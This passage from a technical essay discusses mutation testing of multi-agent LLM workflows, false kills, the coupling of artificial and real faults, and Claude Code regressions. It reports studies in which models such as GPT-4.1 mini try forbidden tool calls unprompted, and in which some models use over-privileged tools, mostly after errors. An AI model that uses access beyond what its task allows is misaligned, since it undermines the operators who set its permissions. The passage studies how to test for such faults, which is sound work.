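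Explicit grants are better evidence. The three smaller suites caught between 49% and 62% of them on outcome, well below the developer suite's 97% for revoked permissions, but ordinary tests still revealed about half of the grants. GPT-4.1 mini evidently tries forbidden actions fairly often without being asked. Kahani and Bagherzadeh point out that with a model that never did so, the smaller suites would have scored zero on forbidden calls.

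Models differ in how often they use tools with more access than a task requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models 544 tasks with six tools each. Any of the six could do the job, but three had more access than necessary, such as a tool that could read a user's whole workspace when the question was about the calendar. The tools with less access returned temporary errors. In more than 30% of tasks, six models used a tool with excess access before trying all the others, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%.

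GPT-5.2 turned to overpowered tools mainly after errors. It chose one first in only 5 tasks, but used one in 13 tasks after trying one modest tool and in 35 after trying two. A test suite that runs only while every tool works may therefore miss an excessive permission that an agent would use during an outage. For the shop, the tester could give the orders agent access to "issue refund", make the handoff to the refunds agent fail, and then send the kettle complaint.

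If ordinary code enforces the permissions, the tester can also check that code without a language model. Pretschner, Mouelhi and Le Traon did this in *Model-Based Tests for Access Control Policies* for a library system with rules such as "borrowers may not borrow books on holidays". Their mutation operators included turning a prohibition into a permission and adding a new rule. Each test sent a request with a specific role, action and situation to the part of the program that allows or denies requests. For the airline, the tester would request a seat change as the FAQ agent and check whether the code allows it. The code gives the same answer every time, so one run is enough. The tester still needs to run the model to find out whether the agent would use a permission it shouldn't have.

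### How often the vote is wrong

The majority vote protects against a single odd run, but not against an agent that often varies. Suppose an unchanged workflow departs from its usual trace in 20% of runs. The chance that at least two of three runs depart is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

so each test has about a 10% chance of killing an exact copy of the original. One successful test is enough for a kill, and each mutant faced several. If the original's runs account for 1,209 of the total (403 tests, three times each), the rest come to about nine tests per mutant. The table shows the chance of a false kill, assuming that the tests are independent.

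| Runs that depart from the usual trace | False kill by one test | False kill by any of nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.0% | 9% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 23% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 63% |

The true rate for these workflows is unknown. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran GPT-4.1 mini ten times on each of 19 tasks and found an average of 1.6 different tool sequences per task. So on average, at least 0.6 of every ten runs, or 6%, departed from the most common sequence. Those tasks involved a single agent, and handoffs give a workflow more opportunities to vary.

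Kahani and Bagherzadeh report no control that compares the original with itself. They say they report the remaining rate of chance kills, but the paper gives no figure. The full suite ranked first and the random suite last in both a smaller pilot and the main experiment, but a stable ranking doesn't show how many of the kills were real. Running the original three more times on each of the 403 tests would have provided a control and added only about 4% to the total number of runs.

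Comparing the mutation study with the earlier study gives some reason for concern. The earlier study used the same ten workflows and model, and recorded how often a test written for a particular item exercised that item. The mutation study recorded how often changing such an item changed how the agents coordinated.

| Item | Exercised in the earlier study | Change detected in the mutation study |
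|---|---|---|
| Allowed tool | 45 of 65 (69%) | Tool removed: 62 of 63 (98%) |
| Handoff | 31 of 41 (76%) | Handoff removed: 39 of 40 (98%) |
| Forbidden pair | 23 of 248 (9%) | Restriction deleted: 91 of 126 (72%) |

The last row is the hardest to explain. If the agent can't call the tool before or after the change, the main difference the trace could show is whether the system blocked an attempt to use it, and the earlier study elicited such attempts for only 9% of pairs. Differences between the two test setups could explain the gap, since each mutant was run on about nine tests instead of one, and deleting a restriction may change what the agent learns about its tools. Chance kills are another plausible explanation, and only a control could distinguish between the two.

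The scores for forbidden calls don't have this problem. The original workflow blocks every forbidden call, so an exact copy can never make one successfully, however much its traces vary. None of the 801 mutants from the twelve operators that leave the forbidden tools blocked was killed on this criterion. The finding that the developer suite missed 44% of the forbidden-call mutants is therefore more reliable than the finding that it missed 28% of the coordination faults.

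False kills would also exaggerate the full suite's advantage on the other two criteria. Suppose a mutant behaves exactly like the original, but one of its nine tests gives a different result by chance. The mutant then counts as killable, the full suite is credited with killing it, and any suite without that test is counted as missing it.

### A comparison of unequal suites

The full suite scores 1.000 by definition because its own tests determine which mutants count as killable. Kahani and Bagherzadeh use it only as a reference point.

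The suites also differ greatly in size. The full suite has 403 tests, the task suite at most 98 and the random suite about 40. The full suite killed about twice as many mutants on coordination as the random suite, but it used ten times as many tests. We would expect the largest suite to kill the most mutants. Pretschner and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using the same number of random tests as their own. Tests that ignored the access rules did no better than random tests, but some strategies based on the rules did considerably better. A similar comparison for agents could give each suite 40 tests and check whether tests aimed at forbidden pairs catch more faults than the rest.

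The three smaller suites only approximate real practice. A real developer might cover fewer agents but test the one permission that most worries the team. The experiment also compared every trace from all four suites with the original's, an advantage that real suites lack. An ordinary end-to-end test checks whether the task succeeded, so it would pass the FAQ agent that changed a seat without permission. The scores therefore show which messages trigger the changed part of a workflow, not whether a team's own checks would detect the change.

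In every workflow, the allowed and forbidden pairs add up to every possible combination of agent and tool, so the forbidden pairs are all those that the developers didn't explicitly allow. The largest workflow has 12 agents and 12 tools, with 12 allowed pairs and 132 forbidden ones. Many of the forbidden pairs may have nothing to do with safety. In one workflow from the earlier study, the "violation" was a social-media agent attempting a web search. A shop with limited money for testing should start with the pairs that could do real harm, such as any agent other than the refunds agent calling "issue refund".

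### Faults in the messages themselves

A handoff can go to the right agent but lose information along the way. OpenAI's toolkit lets developers filter the history that the next agent receives, for example by removing all tool calls. If the shop did this, the refunds agent would no longer see the order record or the policy. The fourteen operators don't alter what a handoff carries, so a filter that removes one item at a time would be a useful addition.

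In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of delaying, dropping or altering messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs. The agents were in flat, sequential or hierarchical arrangements. In runs without faults, messages passed through the same layer of code as in the faulted runs but were left unchanged, so that layer can't explain the difference in results.

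About 80% of the 15,882 faults that reached their target ended in a failed task. Among the failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. When part of a message's content was missing, that share rose to 76.2%, because the message still looked valid and the next agent accepted it.

The flat arrangement succeeded in 53.0% of faulted runs, compared with 3.3% for the sequential arrangement and 3.2% for the hierarchical. Nearly all of this advantage came from the last stage, where one agent passes evidence to another that verifies it or makes the decision. When that message was lost, the flat arrangement's success rate was more than 66 percentage points higher than the others', while at the two earlier stages the arrangements differed by less than one point. The flat arrangement did better mainly because the final agent could still get the evidence by another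 route.

On the same faulted tasks, switching to the flat arrangement fixed between 19% and 27% of the failures, while switching to another model fixed at most 4.5%. If the shop's refunds agent receives the order details only through the front desk's message, a stronger model can't recover a delivery date missing from that message. Permission to call "look up order" would let the agent check the date itself, but adds another permission to test.

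## Whether artificial changes stand in for real faults

A high mutation score is useful only if tests that catch artificial changes also catch real faults. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, define a complex fault as coupled to a set of simple faults when any test that catches all the simple faults also catches the complex one.

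Suppose a model update leads the customer-service agent to accept a name as proof of identity. Under the coupling assumption, a test suite that detects a deleted identity rule should also detect this fault.

### Evidence from ordinary software

Just and colleagues collected 357 real bugs from five Java programs, along with the programmers' fixes. For each bug, they compared test suites that differed only by one test that exposed the bug. If the bug was coupled to mutants, adding that test should also kill at least one more mutant. This happened for 73% of the bugs.

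Increased code coverage explains part of this result. A test that runs code no earlier test has reached will usually kill some mutants there, whatever bug it was meant to expose. Of the 222 tests that reached new code, 94% killed extra mutants, compared with 59% of the 258 that didn't.

The other 95 bugs were not coupled to any mutant. Better operators could have covered 32 of them, for example by swapping two inputs to a function. No obvious operator could have produced the remaining 63, about one in six of all the bugs. Most of these were wrong algorithms, and seven consisted of extra code that the programmer had to delete. The usual operators alter or delete code but don't write new code.

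Just and colleagues also found that test suites with higher mutation scores were more likely to detect real bugs, even when the suites covered the same code. However, they didn't control for the number of tests. A suite of 100 tests will usually kill more mutants and find more bugs than a suite of 10, even if the mutation score itself has no predictive value.

In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) controlled for test suite size. They used 299 real bugs in Java and C programs, many of them from the same collection, and drew thousands of random test suites for each. When the suites varied in size, the correlation between mutation score and bug detection was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of equal size, it fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20. Researchers dispute whether and how to control for size, and Chen, Gopinath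 and colleagues (2020) describe "substantial confusion" about it.

The weak correlation is compatible with the 73% coupling rate. For half of the bugs, Papadakis and colleagues found at least one mutant that the tests detected in almost the same pattern as the bug. But only about 1% of all mutants resembled the bug even moderately, so most of the score came from mutants that were little like the bug.

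Among test suites of equal size, the 10% with the highest mutation scores still detected bugs more often than random suites did, by an average of 11 percentage points for the Java programs and 46 for the C programs. But they were not significantly better at detecting 40% of the Java bugs.

A surviving mutant is therefore a good reason to look for a missing test, but raising a mutation score from 60% to 70% may do little to help detect real faults.

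### AgentAssay's adequacy theorem

Bhardwaj tries to turn the coupling assumption into a guarantee for agents. Let τ be the suite's mutation score, δ the effect of a real regression on the agent's behaviour, and δ₀ the average effect of a single mutation. The theorem states that

probability of detecting the regression ≥ τ × (1 − e^(−δ/δ₀))

For a suite with a score of 0.8 and a regression with the same effect as an average mutation, this gives

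0.8 × (1 − e⁻¹) = 0.8 × 0.632 ≈ 0.51

So a suite that kills 80% of mutants is guaranteed only about a 50% chance of detecting such a regression, while one that kills every mutant is guaranteed a 63% chance.

These figures are low because the proof loosens its bound to simplify it. The proof treats the regression as a chain of L mutations, where L is at least δ/δ₀, each with a probability of at most 1 − τ of escaping the tests. The probability that all of them escape is then at most (1 − τ)ᴸ. With one mutation and a score τ of 0.8, this is 0.2, so the chance of detection is at least 0.80. The proof then replaces this expression with two looser ones, which give 0.55 and 0.51.

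The theorem's more serious weakness is its premises, one of which is that every regression is a chain of mutations from the catalogue. Suppose a manager adds the instruction "Refund anything under 100 dollars at once". None of the twelve operators would produce this sentence, since noise injection adds only irrelevant or distracting text. There is also no chain of them that would remove the line of control logic that ends the run after a handover.

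The proof also assumes that the effects of the separate mutations add up to at least the effect of the regression. Suppose the identity rule appears in both the prompt and the description of "issue refund". Deleting either copy alone changes nothing, so both mutants count as equivalent and are left out of the score. Deleting both stops the identity checks, even though the separate effects add up to zero. A suite with no identity tests could still score 100%.

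Another premise of the proof is that the tests catch or miss each mutation independently. Suppose a suite kills 80% of mutants, and all the survivors involve identity checks. If a regression combines three of those survivors, the probability of missing all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%, by the proof, but the suite actually misses all three every time. Real survivors can cluster similarly. In Kahani and Bagherzadeh's workflows, the developer suite caught 97% of revoked permissions but only 62% of added ones.

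Finally, the proof assumes that a suite that catches one part of a regression will catch the whole. This fails when two changes cancel each other out on the tested tasks:

| Change | 60-dollar kettle | 500-dollar claim | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downgrade to a more cautious model | Handed to a human | Handed to a human | Kettle test fails |
| Delete the 200-dollar rule | Refunded | Refunded without approval | Large-claim test fails |
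| Both | Refunded | Handed to a human | Both tests pass |

In this invented example, the cautious model applies the 200-dollar rule too broadly, but without the rule it hands over only claims that seem large. The tests kill both single mutants but not the combination of the two. If the agent with both changes refunds a 250-dollar claim without approval, that is a real regression that neither test covers.

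### What AgentAssay's experiments tested

The AgentAssay paper reports no mutation scores and no real or injected faults to compare with them. Its experiments therefore can't provide "initial evidence" for the coupling effect in agents, although Bhardwaj writes that they do.

Of the 7,605 runs, 5,250 measured how much agents vary across five models and three kinds of task: shopping, customer support and writing code. Four of the five models each generated an average of only 106 to 142 tokens per run, about the length of a paragraph. Cost and response time varied a great deal in these runs, but the runs reveal little about faults in long tasks.

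In a separate experiment on detecting regressions, pass/fail tests had a detection power of zero, while tests based on behavioural fingerprints had 86%. Bhardwaj calls this the most striking result and concludes that fingerprints detect changes that pass/fail tests miss.

Power normally means the probability of detecting a real change, but Bhardwaj introduced no fault. The pass rate stayed at 100% for every model and task, so the pass/fail tests correctly detected no drop.

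The meaning of the 86% depends on which runs the fingerprint test compared. If both sets came from the same unchanged agent, every detection was a false alarm, and the false-alarm rate was 86% instead of the intended 5%. If the sets differed, for example because a supplier had updated a model between them, the test may have found a real change in behaviour, though there is no evidence that the change was harmful. The paper doesn't identify any difference between the sets. A control comparing two sets of runs from the same unchanged agent would show how many of the detections were false.

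The result for the full system is harder to explain. Its reported power is 94% using only stored traces, with no new runs. But a new version of an agent has no stored traces until someone runs it, and Bhardwaj states in another theorem that regression detection generally requires new runs of the candidate version. The 94% therefore can't be the probability of detecting a fault in a version that has never run.

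The paper also gives conflicting values for the power of the fingerprint test (86% and 79%) and of the full system (94% and 98%). Bhardwaj leaves experiments with injected regressions to a later conference version.

### What makes an operator realistic

Bhardwaj proposes four principles for designing operators. Mutations should range from subtle to severe, change only one component, imitate changes that happen in practice, and combine in meaningful ways.

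Changing one component at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a failure, but it can be unrealistic. A developer who moves an agent to a new model often edits the prompt in the same release. Single mutations would miss a fault that appears only when both change, just as tests of single tool faults can miss the effect of two faults occurring together. The principle of combining mutations addresses this, but the catalogue doesn't specify which combinations to test.

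It is also unclear what makes a mutation realistic. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing Studies* (Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues, 2023) discusses research that uses machine learning to create faults that resemble real ones in their code. But looking like a real fault is different from behaving like one. Changing "Verify identity" to "Confirm identity" looks like an edit a developer might make, but it may have no effect. Deleting all of an agent's earlier reasoning on every turn looks artificial, yet Anthropic released a bug that did almost exactly this.

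### Three faults in Claude Code

In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), Anthropic traced users' complaints of worse results from its coding program to three separate changes.

| Change | Active in 2026 | Closest of the twelve operators | Result of tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Version downgrade | Slightly lower ability, which Anthropic accepted |
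| Earlier reasoning repeatedly deleted after a session had been idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Context truncation | No fault found |
| New instruction to keep messages short | April 16 to 20 | Noise injection | No fault found |

None of these is a close match. Lowering the reasoning effort did not change the model, truncation removes text of any kind, and the new instruction was relevant to the agent's work.

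The tests did detect the effect of lower reasoning effort. Medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, and high effort sometimes took so long that the program seemed to freeze. Anthropic released the change to medium effort, then reversed it after users said they preferred the more capable setting. Mutation testing would count this change as killed, because the tests detected it. Anthropic misjudged how much ability to give up for speed, which a mutation score doesn't measure.

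A programming error caused the loss of reasoning. Anthropic had meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the bug deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive.

This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, one of which was a display change that hid it in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

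A truncation mutant might not have helped. A test suite could have killed a mutant that deleted old reasoning in every session and still missed the real bug, if none of its tests resumed a session after an idle hour. Just and colleagues found four similar bugs in ordinary software. In one, part of the program failed to call a shared function that checked for missing data. The existing tests killed every mutant in the shared function but didn't detect the missing call.

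The new instruction limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing showed no loss of quality. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. In one of them, this instruction caused a 3% drop. Anthropic says the instruction reduced quality "in combination with other prompt changes", so testing it with an older prompt might not have revealed the problem.

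Removing lines one at a time is instruction dropout, applied here to an agent that was already faulty. Deleting the harmful line improved the agent's results. AgentAssay's documentation describes counting a mutant as killed only when its pass rate falls. A tool that follows this rule would have recorded the improved agent as a survivor. Testers who use dropout to look for harmful instructions therefore need to check for improvements as well.

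According to InfoQ (2026), the original evaluations were too narrow to detect a drop of 3%. A drop that small is also hard to distinguish from chance. Bhardwaj's sample-size formula gives about 3,200 runs of each version to detect a fall in pass rate from 80% to 77% with 90% power.

Traces can provide earlier evidence. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in that audit, but it describes similar symptoms. A test that compared the order of tool calls could have detected such a shift even if the pass rate had barely changed.

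The three changes also affected different users at different times, so they looked like a general and inconsistent decline. Two of them overlapped from March 26 to April 7. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every system prompt change. It will also have more staff use the public version, and will more gradually release changes that might reduce ability.

### Real faults that no operator models

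Willison (2026) points out that all three problems in the Claude Code cases were in the harness, not the model. Bhardwaj's catalogue has no operators for control logic, so it can sometimes reproduce the symptoms of such a fault but not the fault itself.

Another example is the dog breed identifier in Kim's study, whose code hid failed calls to a retired model. Neither of Bhardwaj's model operators would reproduce this fault or the sudden withdrawal of a model, because both replace the old model with a working one.

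Some faults occur only part of the time. Anthropic had also published an earlier report on three bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's responses. Each of Bhardwaj's prompt, tool and model operators changes the agent for every run, which makes the fault easier to detect. Suppose a fault lowers the customer-service agent's pass rate from 90% to 50%. If it affects every run, detecting it takes about 19 runs of each version. If it affects one run in ten, the overall pass rate is

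0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.86

and detecting the fall takes about 1,130 runs of each.

These incidents suggest several additions to the catalogue:

- **Add a plausible instruction**, such as a limit on the length of replies, and check whether the agent still does its job.
- **Delete only the agent's earlier reasoning**, while keeping the customer's messages and the tool results.
- **Trigger a change after a particular event**, such as an hour without a message, to see whether any test reaches that state.
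- **Apply a change to only some runs**, so that the test has to detect an intermittent fault.
- **Hide an error in the control logic**, for example by replacing a failed model call with a standard answer.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh's permission and handoff operators cover another part of the control logic, including removed restrictions. But adding operators still doesn't show that the artificial changes are coupled to real faults.

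A team can test the assumption on its own agent by adapting the method of Just and colleagues. The team needs a record of past regressions, including the agent's configuration before and after each fix. For each regression, it writes a test that usually fails on the faulty version and passes on the fixed one. It then makes mutants of the fixed version and checks whether the new test kills any that the old suite missed. The team also needs to repeat the runs and include an unchanged copy of the agent to estimate how many of these kills are due to chance.

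To detect the lost-reasoning bug, the new test would resume a task after an idle hour and ask the agent to continue work that depended on an earlier decision. If the test killed no mutants beyond those the suite already killed, the bug would not be coupled to the catalogue, and a high mutation score would not show that the suite could detect a similar bug.
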